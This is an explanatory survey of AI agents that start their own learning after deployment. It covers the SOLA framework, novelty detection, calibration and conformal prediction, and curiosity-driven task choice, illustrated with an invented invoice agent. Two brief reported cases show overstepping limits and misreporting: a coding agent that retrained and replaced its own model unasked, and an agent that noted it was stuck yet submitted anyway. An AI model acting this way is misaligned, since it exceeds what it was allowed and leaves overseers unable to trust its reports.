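# AI agents that choose what to learn and ask others for the labels

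## What it means for an agent to run its own learning

Self-initiated learning is learning that an AI agent starts and carries out after deployment, without an engineer directing it. For most AI systems, engineers decide what the system should know, collect the examples, run the training and release the result, which stays the same until they release a new version. An agent that runs its own learning does much of that work itself while doing its ordinary job. It has to detect what it does not know and judge whether the gap matters. It then has to get the right answer from a person, another agent or later events, and store that answer in a way that lasts.

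Zhiyuan Chen and Bing Liu explain the idea in their textbook *Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) with a hotel robot that greets guests. When its camera picks up John, a guest it has learned before, it greets him by name. Then a man comes in whose face it doesn't recognise, so the robot welcomes him and asks his name. He answers "David". The robot takes some pictures of him and learns to recognise his face from them, and the next time they meet, it greets him by name.

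The name "David" is a label, an answer attached to an example to tell a learner what is correct. The pictures are the examples, and each guest is a class, a category into which the robot sorts the pictures. Training means adjusting a model until its outputs match the labels. Training usually happens before deployment, but this robot does some of its training while deployed in the lobby, using a label it obtained itself.

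In a real lobby, something unfamiliar might be a dog or a courier. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) gives the robot a crude rule for such cases. A person with luggage is probably a guest and worth learning, while a person without luggage gets no response. If the robot meets an animal, it should alert a hotel employee and learn to recognise the animal. Even this crude rule needs a good deal of prior knowledge, because the robot must know what people, dogs and suitcases look like before it can tell which kind of unknown thing it has met.

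### Closed world and open world

Classical machine learning rests on the closed-world assumption, which holds that every class the system meets in use was present in its training. Write Y_train for the set of classes in the training data and Y_test for the set that turns up afterwards. The closed-world assumption is then

Y_test ⊆ Y_train

and an open world is any setting where it fails, because at least one class turns up that training never covered:

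Y_test − Y_train ≠ ∅

A face recogniser built on the closed-world assumption can only identify a person as one of the guests it already knows. If a new guest, David, looked most like John, the robot would call him John.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that a bigger training set is not enough, because real life keeps producing rare cases that no collection contains and the world keeps changing after the collection is finished. They criticize current practice for leaving learning to human experts. Engineers gather the data, clean it and design the training, and the deployed model then learns "essentially *nothing*" from its own experience. That is slightly too strong for products that keep notes between sessions, but it fairly describes the model itself in most of them.

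*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes self-initiated learning from what it calls open-world learning by who starts the update. In open-world learning, the system flags unfamiliar inputs, people label them, and engineers start the update. Detecting unknown classes therefore does not by itself make learning self-initiated. In self-initiated learning, the agent starts the update while in use, without an engineer's involvement. The technical machinery can be almost the same in both.

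### The SOLA framework

The 2022 paper gives the fullest account of how such an agent would fit together, in a framework it calls SOLA (Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation). A SOLA agent meets five conditions. It does open-world learning. It starts that learning itself after deployment, without engineers. It creates its own learning tasks and gathers the correct labels for them by interacting with users and its surroundings. It keeps learning new tasks indefinitely, without retraining on the old ones. Finally, it responds sensibly to whatever is new, so that it keeps doing its main job while it learns.

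The learning runs in three steps:

1. **Detect novelty.** The agent picks out inputs that belong to none of its known classes. It does this by scoring how far an input lies from each known class and applying a cut-off.
2. **Get labels and create a task.** The agent groups the novel inputs, so that each group stands for one new class, and finds out what each group is. It can do the grouping alone, but Liu and colleagues expect better groups and more meaningful names if people help. If there are too few examples it collects more, from users or from the web.
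3. **Learn incrementally.** The agent adds the new class to what it already knows.

Grouping, the second step, is trivial with David because he is the only new guest. It would become the hard step if a conference party of thirty arrived at once.

Liu and colleagues place eight modules around these steps and give each one a letter. The descriptions in the table below follow their paper, and the last column applies each module to the hotel robot.

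| Module | What it does | In the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| L, learner | Builds models that recognise known classes and detect novel inputs; adds new classes | Learns David's face and keeps John's |
| K, knowledge base and world model | Holds earlier learning and general knowledge | Links luggage with guests |
| M, model | Makes the running decisions, including "known or novel?" | Finds no match for David |
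| R, relevance | Decides whether a novelty bears on the job | Passes over a new vase |
| C, characteriser | Describes the novelty in terms the agent already has | "A person with a suitcase" |
| A, adaptor | Plans a response and sets up the learning task | Plans to ask a name and take pictures |
| S, risk assessment | Weighs the harm of a wrong response | Considers the insult of treating a regular as a stranger |
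| I, interaction | Communicates with people and other agents | Asks the question |

An agent can have several copies of this set of modules. The robot's dialogue system, its main performer, has one, and its vision system, a supporting function, can have another with its own criterion for what counts as new. Liu and colleagues add that some agents need fewer modules and that every module should itself be able to learn. The second point is a large demand, but they mention it only in passing.

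SOLA is a design, and there is little evidence that it works as a whole. The paper describes one working system, a chatbot that learns new wordings for commands it can already carry out, and its builders say it handles only simple commands. Liu's view had not softened much by early 2026, when he told the publication Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, that even the most discussed new methods still relied on people to supply neatly packaged data.

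The idea also has a forerunner in Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019), which starts with the example of an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. The vehicle strays into a region with unfamiliar kelp, distorted sonar echoes and a volcanic vent whose chemistry degrades its batteries. Without being told that anything has changed, it must work out from limited experience when the change happened and what revised knowledge would restore acceptable performance, and it must do so before the surroundings change again. Langley lists four elements such an agent needs: one to perform the job, one to monitor for mismatches between expectation and observation, one to diagnose which piece of knowledge is at fault, and one to repair that piece. Langley wrote that researchers had studied each element separately but had not combined them in one system.

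Langley's list does not include asking others. The vehicle is alone under water and has to infer the answer from its own instruments. SOLA's agent works among people and other agents who may know the answer. Learning takes much less work when it can ask them, but the agent then depends on what they tell it.

### Four kinds of learning that look similar

Self-initiated learning is easy to confuse with several older lines of research because they often use the same techniques. The useful way to tell them apart is to ask who chose the material.

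In **active learning**, the learner is given a set of unlabelled examples and picks the ones for which a label would help most. For example, a bank with a million unlabelled transactions and enough money to label five thousand might use active learning to choose which five thousand. Someone has already assembled the set and decided what the labels will be about. The robot in the lobby had no such set, so when David walked in, it had to establish that there was something to label at all. Liu and colleagues describe labels gathered this way as free. No annotator has to be paid, but David does have to stop and answer.

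**Continual learning** means learning a sequence of tasks without retraining on everything from the start. The learner aims to use earlier knowledge to learn each new task better, and to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. SOLA is a form of continual learning and shares both aims. In continual learning experiments, engineers usually supply the tasks and data in a prepared order, which Liu and colleagues call a key limitation of the field. Liu's University of Illinois Chicago web page, *Lifelong and Continual Learning*, lists discovering new tasks as a characteristic of lifelong learning, the older name for continual learning. By that standard, most published work covers only part of the subject.

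In **teacher-led robot learning**, a person teaches a robot the names of objects through an interface, and the vocabulary has no preset limit. Seabra Lopes and Chauhan built systems of this kind in 2007 and 2008. The learning is interactive and incremental, and to an observer it might look just like the scene with David. But the teacher decides what to teach and how. Even if the robot sees many suitcases, it won't learn the word unless the teacher chooses to teach it.

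**Curiosity-driven learning** comes closest to self-initiation. The agent rewards itself for encountering novel things or finding where its predictions fail, and so chooses its own material. Unlike a SOLA robot, a curiosity-driven robot has no outside task, so a new vase in the lobby is as rewarding as a new guest, perhaps more so. A SOLA robot that greets guests would use its relevance module to filter out the vase.

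### An invented office agent, and what an update can change

Most agents in use in 2026 run on language models and work with documents. A hypothetical office agent, for example, processes supplier invoices for a mid-sized company. For each invoice, it reads the supplier, the amount and the description, assigns one of forty cost categories, checks the purchase order and passes the invoice on for payment. It can ask the accounts clerk, the purchasing manager or whoever placed the order, and it can query other software agents, such as one that maintains the supplier register. It also gets some answers without asking, such as when a payment bounces or an auditor moves an invoice to another category at the end of the quarter. Anyone or anything that supplies a label, including all of these, is a label source.

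Suppose the hypothetical agent receives an invoice for carbon-removal credits, which fits none of the forty categories. If the agent finds out where such invoices belong, where is that knowledge stored?

It could go into the model's **weights**, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. It could go into the **context**, the text the model has in front of it, which is the easiest place to put something but also the easiest to lose it from, because the context normally disappears with the session. It could go into a **memory** outside the model, a store of notes or past cases that the agent searches and loads into its context when they seem relevant. It could go into the **surrounding program**, the code that decides when to call the model and with what instructions. For example, a new rule might send every environmental invoice to the purchasing manager first. Or the invented agent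 could write itself a new **tool**, such as a script that looks up a credit's serial number in a public registry. An update is any change of this sort that lasts, so a change to the context counts only if the agent carries it from session to session.

Whether an agent stores what it learns in a memory file or in its weights affects how easily people can check it. A colleague can open a memory file, read "carbon-removal credits go under category 31", and delete the line if it is wrong. Nobody can read a change to the weights that way, and it may alter how the agent handles invoices that have nothing to do with carbon. It also affects everyone who uses the same model, whereas a private note affects only one agent.

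For now, agents store most lasting updates as text. According to Transformer's article, developers freeze a frontier model's weights at deployment, and the assistant Claude consults a separate database when it appears to remember a user. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, likewise observe that the field largely treats continual learning in language models as managing context. However, some models can now change their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), the education writer Stephen Downes describes a language model by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that does this. They tested it by giving it a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models repaired themselves better. In the experiments of Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent with a routine repair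 job retrained and replaced the model it ran on, though nobody had told it to train anything.

### Five decisions

The learning loop is the repeated sequence of noticing a gap, choosing a task, getting labels, updating and checking the result. Somebody or something has to make a decision at five points in it. For the invented invoice agent they look like this:

1. **What counts as a gap?** The carbon invoice fits no category well, but it fits "professional services" about as well as some invoices the agent files there without hesitation. Someone has to say how poor a fit is poor enough.
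2. **What is worth learning?** If the company buys carbon credits once, a one-off answer will do. If it has signed a five-year contract, a new category might pay for itself.
3. **Whom to ask?** The clerk knows the accounting rules and the purchasing manager knows what the company bought. The supplier-register agent replies in a second and may have no idea.
4. **Which answers to believe?** The clerk might be guessing. Two colleagues might disagree.
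5. **Which updates to keep?** The new rule could be right for this invoice and wrong for the next twenty, or it could upset the filing of invoices that the agent used to get right.

SOLA's model, relevance module, adaptor and interaction module cover gaps, relevance and asking. SOLA offers much less on belief and keeping. Liu and colleagues call the labels "ground truth", and the robot stores whatever name a guest gives, even if the guest says "John" as a joke. None of the eight modules is responsible for testing an answer or checking an update before it takes effect. The risk module assesses the agent's own responses. Liu and colleagues list detecting and repairing wrong knowledge among their open problems and note that little work exists on it.

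An agent can be partly autonomous in its learning. Real systems divide the five decisions between the agent and others, and the division varies from system to system.

*Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (2025) describes a perception system for self-driving cars that detects objects it was never trained on but lets the user decide which of them are worth learning. The system then finds similar images in a large unlabelled collection and adds the new class to its network.

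The mobile robot in *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) chooses which images a person labels as it learns to judge which ground it can drive over. It compares each new camera image with those it has stored. If even the closest match is too different, it asks a human annotator to mark up the new image and then quickly retrains. The designers still influence how often it asks, because they help set the threshold for "too different". That threshold is the average distance between stored images and their nearest neighbours, plus a number of standard deviations that the designers pick. With a higher number, the robot asks less often and drives on even when images are less familiar.

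Hidden settings of this kind qualify even the strongest claims. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SOLA that Liu co-wrote, describes an agent that "takes full control" of its learning. The program starts out knowing half the classes in an image collection. It then receives a mixed stream of images from both halves, flags unfamiliar ones, obtains their labels and learns them immediately. But the researchers chose the cut-off for "unfamiliar" by experiment, and they decided that a new class counts as well learned after thirty labelled examples. Using thirty reduced the number of questions by about 26% and accuracy by 0.36%, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

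The experiments also simulated the asking. The paper's introduction describes human co-workers or other agents supplying the labels, but the program read each label from the dataset, where it was correct and instantly available. It never had to choose whom to ask or decide whether to believe the reply. The results are good evidence about detecting and adding new classes, but they provide no evidence about getting answers from busy or mistaken people.

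The company in the invented example could divide decisions about learning between the agent and its staff in almost any way. It might let the agent detect gaps and choose whom to ask, have the purchasing manager decide on new categories, and have the clerk approve each new filing rule before it takes effect. The division could also depend on the kind of update. The agent might be allowed to save a note about one supplier's odd invoice layout on its own, but an engineer would have to approve any retraining of the model.

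## Noticing what the agent does not know

The learning loop begins only when the agent detects a gap in its knowledge. If the hotel robot mistakes David for John, it has no reason to ask his name, so it learns nothing. Detection matters again later in the loop, because a learner that can't tell new inputs from familiar ones will also confuse new classes with old ones.

### Distance from the known classes

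To measure how far an input lies from each known class, a SOLA agent first turns the input into a set of numbers, its internal representation. The novelty score is the smallest of the distances:

score(x) = min { d(x, class 1), ..., d(x, class k) }

Liu and colleagues count x as novel if its score reaches a threshold. They take the smallest distance because an input is familiar if it resembles even one known class. John's face is unlike most other guests' faces, but it is close to the robot's earlier pictures of John.

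The choice of distance depends on the application. If the members of each class follow a bell curve, designers can use the z-score, which is the distance from the class mean divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the members spread. Take a detector with a single measurement and two classes. Class A has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and class B has mean 20 and standard deviation 1. An input of 15 arrives:

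- distance to A = |15 − 10| / 2 = 2.5
- distance to B = |15 − 20| / 1 = 5
- score = min(2.5, 5) = 2.5

The agent treats the input as novel if the threshold is 2, but files it under A if the threshold is 3. The input lies five units from both means, but it scores closer to A because A's members are more spread out. The calculation gives no reason to prefer 2 over 3, so a person has to choose, as Kaymak and colleagues did in their image experiments. In this case, the choice determines whether the agent learns anything.

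### Why most alarms can be false

A low threshold catches more novelties but also flags more familiar inputs. On a bell curve, about 4.6% of a class's own members lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and about 0.3% lie more than three away. A false-alarm rate near 5% sounds tolerable until one considers how rare novelty is in most jobs. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, and a detector flags 95% of the novel inputs and 5% of the familiar ones:

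| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (about 16%) are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. If 10% of the inputs were novel, the same detector would be quite usable, raising 950 true alarms and 450 false ones.

A detector's test results can mislead a buyer whose work contains less novelty than the test. In the experiments of Kaymak and colleagues, half the classes were new to the program at the start. An invoice office would see far less novelty, and if its agent asked the clerk a question after every alarm, the clerk would spend most of the time answering needless questions.

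### Novel in itself or novel in context

An agent that has never seen a tiger will find one novel wherever it appears. Liu and colleagues call this absolute novelty. A deer in a crowded city street is novel even to an agent that knows both deer and streets, because the probability of meeting a deer there is very low. They call this contextual novelty, or surprise.

A distance score would miss the deer because it closely matches a known class. To catch it, the agent needs an estimate of P(x | Q), the probability of the object x in the context Q. The invented office agent needs both kinds of detection. The invoice for carbon-removal credits matches none of its forty categories. A catering invoice matches one well, but the clerk would want to know if it was dated during a week when the office was closed.

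An outlier is a data point far from most of the others, but it can be entirely familiar. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far above the company's other salaries but surprises nobody. A detector that looked only at amounts would flag the invented company's annual insurance premium every January. One-off anomalies, such as a garbled scan, match nothing the agent knows but don't justify a new class because they may never recur.

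Liu's web page *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification* distinguishes open-world learning from traditional outlier detection, which searches a dataset already collected. An open-world agent has to reject unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, using a classifier trained only on examples of the known classes.

### Working out what a novelty resembles

In *Unifying Continual Learning, OOD Detection & Open World Learning*, Liu (2023) recalls a road test in which a self-driving car stopped at a T-junction and would not move. The road was clear in every direction, and the human driver had to take over. Debugging showed that a sensor had detected a pebble.

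The car had detected something unfamiliar but had no useful description of it. In SOLA, a characteriser produces such a description, or characterisation, which guides the choice of response. It can describe the thing by resemblance, so that the car treats something that looks like a dog as a dog, or by attributes, such as whether it is moving, how fast and in which direction. The description "small, flat and not moving" would probably have been enough to get the car past the pebble.

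Liu and colleagues pair each characterisation with a response. If the agent cannot characterise the novelty, it takes a low-risk default action. The hotel robot does nothing, and a car slows down or stops. At the T-junction, the default avoided a collision but left the car stuck, so a default is best treated as a way to gain time. Liu thinks the car should have asked its passengers, who would have told it to drive on.

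Liu and colleagues point out that most applications have few possible responses, which makes characterisation a less open-ended problem. A car, for example, can slow down, stop or swerve. Designers can start from that list and build detectors for the properties that determine which response is appropriate. The invented office agent can pay an invoice, hold it or send it back. If the agent can establish that the carbon invoice comes from a registered supplier and matches a valid purchase order, it can safely hold the invoice for a day and ask, even though it has no category for that invoice.

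### Language models have no list of classes

The office agent's language model has no fixed set of classes from which to measure distance. Its training text covers almost everything, including carbon credits. The missing knowledge is usually specific, such as this company's rule for filing them. Researchers therefore tend to measure how uncertain the model is about its answer instead of how strange the input is.

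One signal of uncertainty is **token probabilities**. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, even though a longer answer may be just as reliable. For example, six tokens at 90% each give 53%, and twenty give 12%.

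A common way to estimate whether a model knows an answer is to show it its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question-answering dialogues, found that this probability was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The probability changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer, and barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer.

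**Agreement between repeated answers** is another signal. A model that gives seven different answers when asked the same question twenty times is probably guessing. But a model can also make the same mistake all twenty times, and several models can share it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models predict whether coding agents would complete 100 software tasks. Before any work began, the three models agreed on the outcome for 87% of the tasks, but 13% of those shared predictions were right.

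The easiest signal to obtain is the model's **stated confidence**, a percentage it gives when asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that this percentage is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. That goes a little too far, since stated confidence often carries some information, but it is a good reason not to take the percentage literally.

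### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

None of these signals comes with a rule for how much confidence is enough. Conformal prediction derives one from past cases. Suppose the invented company wants its agent to be wrong about an invoice's category at most 10% of the time:

1. The clerk supplies the correct categories for N = 99 past invoices.
2. For each invoice, the agent computes 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct category. A high score means the model did badly.
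3. The agent sorts the scores and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With ε = 0.1 this is the 90th smallest. Call its value q, and suppose q = 0.7.
4. For a new invoice, the agent keeps every category with a probability of at least 1 − q, which here is 0.3.

The set of categories that survive, C(x), contains the correct one, y, with a guaranteed probability:

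P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

If the model gives "software" a probability of 0.85, only that category passes the cut-off and the agent files the invoice. If it gives "staff training" 0.45 and "software" 0.35, both pass and the agent asks. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the cut-off is based on how the model performed on real cases. But it requires the new invoices to come from the same mix as the 99 old ones.

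*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots in a system called KnowNo. For example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, which is a single token, so length no longer distorts the answer's probability. Conformal prediction removes the unlikely letters. If one is left, the robot acts, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose among them. For jobs with several steps, the method calibrates on whole sequences and scores each by its least likely step.

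The team calibrated KnowNo on 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They compared it with a simpler method that used the same probabilities without calibration and added options until their combined probability reached a set level.

| Test and target | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
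| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans with fewer questions, but the sorting robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan and a robot arm can still drop things. With conformal prediction, a worse model leads the robot to ask more questions rather than make more mistakes. When the team switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but requests for help rose to 86%.

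The guarantee assumes that the person helps honestly and correctly, and that new situations resemble the calibration examples. The second assumption is a serious restriction in an open world. Option E covers cases where the right step isn't on the list, but only if the model gives E enough probability. Conformal prediction handles uncertainty between the listed options well, but its guarantee doesn't extend to truly new kinds of cases.

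Researchers still build on KnowNo's method three years later, though its models are out of date. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to free-form answers, where there are no options to count. The adapted version is used to decide whether the model should answer at all, and 75% of the answers it allowed were correct.

### How well current models judge themselves

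A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers usefully if it gives higher confidence to the ones more likely to be right.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict which open conjectures it would settle. In August 2026, the model picked 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and the researchers removed 13 as unsuitable. Its average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Forecasting 50% every time would have scored better on squared error. However, the model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with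 five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have used the forecasts to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would settle.

Results on easier tasks are mixed. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested them on reading charts and searching financial documents. The table compares average stated confidence with actual success.

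| Task | Model | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |
| Judging finished software patches (Kaddour and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Naming an author (*Frontier models need only one text*) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23% | 17% |
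| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27% |
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |

Models are usually overconfident, but Claude Fable 5.2 is the exception. Some of the newest models estimate their success rate at naming authors fairly accurately, but that is not enough to conclude that overconfidence is fading. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points when they judged whether text contained made-up claims. Across the main group of models in that study, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%. A company would therefore have to measure an agent's calibration on the company's own invoices.

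An agent's stated confidence can even fail to rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. On a narrow task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence was weakly related to correctness for Claude Fable 5 and unrelated to it for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated slightly higher confidence when it was wrong.

Training may be part of the cause. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make calibration worse. Scoring also contributes, because a test that counts only correct answers favours guessing over declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience, whose main index penalises wrong answers but not declining. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly (68%) but ranks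 third on the index with 46, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54.

Agents that work through many steps are even harder to calibrate, because small errors accumulate and tools add more. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, therefore estimate confidence from features of an agent's whole run instead of its last answer. Asking an agent how the work is going seems to help little. Kaddour and colleagues collected agents' forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each software task. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. Its results also support using agents' confidence for ranking, and recalibrating it before treating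 it as a probability.

### The gap that raises no alarm

A threshold can only catch doubt that shows up in the score. If the invented agent gives "professional services" a probability of 0.9 for the carbon invoice, the invoice passes every reasonable cut-off and the agent misfiles it.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents miss gaps in the information they are given. They planted three to five gaps in each of 300 database and programming tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could ask about the gaps. With full information, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to find the gaps themselves, they solved 5% to 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the gaps in the database tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%.

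When the GPT models failed, they mostly carried on with false beliefs and showed no sign of detecting a gap, whereas Claude often did detect one. In 45% of one group of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. Many gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude had the task description but no access to the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access, so a check at the start of a job would miss most of them.

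Agents sometimes proceed even after receiving evidence that they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, identical except for a change that made it wrong to proceed with one of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models did best when a necessary tool was missing and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, as when an invoice lists 400 units and the purchase order lists 40. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign.

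Those models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, but more recent results are not much better. In *From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026), Tang, Fan and colleagues had four frontier models plan delivery routes, staffing and similar operations while a simulated colleague held facts missing from the records, such as that one driver had to be back by 10:00. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. Their questions were only loosely related to what the plan depended on, uncovering 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference.

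There is evidence that training can help agents notice what they do not know. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized open model for asking about real gaps and penalised it for irrelevant questions. The model got better at finding gaps, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) cites earlier work in which specially trained small models sometimes declined questions more appropriately than models ten times their size.

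In the author-naming test, the newest models varied in how often they gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 0.3% of its answers, the two Gemini 4 models in just over 3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.1%. As an illustration, if the same rates applied in the invented office, 10,000 invoices would include between 30 and 510 confident mistakes.

Irrelevant files can make the problem worse. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the financial folders, the share of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to answer with search budget remaining, and got wrong, rose from 15% to 33%. An audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader marked answers, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

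The agent won't ask about a mistake of this kind, so another person or agent has to find it. In the invented office, that might be the auditor who moves the carbon invoice at the end of the quarter. A second agent told to look for faults could find some mistakes sooner. Kaddour and colleagues found that ordinary reviewing agents gave 72% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, and that instructing them to look for bugs cut that share to 45%. The clerk could also check a random sample of the invoices that the agent filed without asking. If 3% of them were wrong, a sample of 200 would include about six errors.

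## Choosing which tasks are worth learning

An agent will usually find more gaps in its knowledge than it has time to fill. SOLA's relevance module first filters out novelties that don't bear on the agent's job. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a self-driving car should attend to unfamiliar objects that are on the road or could move onto it, and ignore those in the shops alongside.

A relevance check doesn't rank the gaps that pass it. In one week, the hypothetical office agent might fail on foreign tax codes and on handwritten delivery notes, and both would pass because they matter for invoices. The check also doesn't show whether the agent could learn to close a gap. For example, practice won't help if nobody can read the handwriting.

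Much of the research on ranking tasks comes from work on curiosity-driven agents. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) calls an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it sets its own goals and learns to reach them using its own learning signals. Researchers call its self-generated rewards intrinsic motivation. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) compares curiosity-driven learning with the way animals with complex behaviour play while they are immature. The agent learns for the sake of learning, on the reasoning that it will later adapt better to a wide range of problems.

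### Novelty, prediction error and learning progress

Besides novelty and prediction error, a curiosity-driven agent can follow learning progress, which is how fast its success on a task is changing. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to 2007 work by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan. Oudeyer and Cédric Colas, a longtime researcher of autotelic agents, co-wrote both *MAGELLAN* and the paper by Sigaud and colleagues.

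Suppose the invented office agent has a spare hour and can practise one of three prediction tasks on old invoices. Task A is predicting the cost category of stationery invoices, and task B is predicting the cost category of software invoices. Task C is predicting the last digit of the reference number that the bank randomly generates for each payment.

| Task | Success last month | Success now | Error now | Progress |
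|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stationery | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| B, software | 40% | 55% | 45% | 15 points |
| C, random digit | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 |

A learning-progress rule picks B, but a rule based on error or uncertainty picks C, because all ten digits are equally likely and the agent is wrong nine times in ten. The second rule will pick C again next month because the error never falls. A novelty rule could make the same mistake if it counted every new reference number as unfamiliar.

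Some designers use a simpler rule and choose tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the agent succeeds about half the time. This rule also selects B here, but it would keep an agent predicting coin tosses forever.

Gaven and colleagues define the learning progress on a goal g as the improvement that the next k practice attempts would bring:

LP(g) = P_later(g) − P_now(g)

where P is the probability of success. Nobody can measure future success, so most systems use past progress, P_now − P_earlier, as a stand-in. Many also ignore the sign. If success on task A fell from 95% to 80%, the score would be 15 points and A would be back on the list, which is a useful defence against forgetting.

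The stand-in has three weaknesses. An agent that has never succeeded at a task shows no progress on it, so a hard but learnable task looks the same as an impossible one until the first success. Small samples can also mislead. If the office agent tried task B only 20 times each month, the rise from 40% to 55% would be only three extra successes, which could easily be luck. Finally, learning progress doesn't measure usefulness. An office agent that chose tasks by progress alone would keep playing chess while it was improving quickly, so it needs to check tasks for relevance before ranking them by progress.

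### Finding learnable goals among 25,000

Measuring progress on every goal takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them. Earlier systems used groups of goals defined by experts and measured progress for each group. MAGELLAN instead learns to estimate progress on each goal. A second copy of the agent's language model predicts the agent's chance of success at a given goal. The system keeps older versions of this predictor, and the difference between the old and new predictions is the estimated progress. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, succeeding at growing one plant also changes the estimates for other plants.

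Gaven and colleagues tested it in a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. For example, the agent couldn't grow a lion in a scene with no water, because the lion's food chain starts with a plant that needs watering. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. The agent chose some goals at random and the others in proportion to its estimated progress on them. The random share fell from 100% to 20%.

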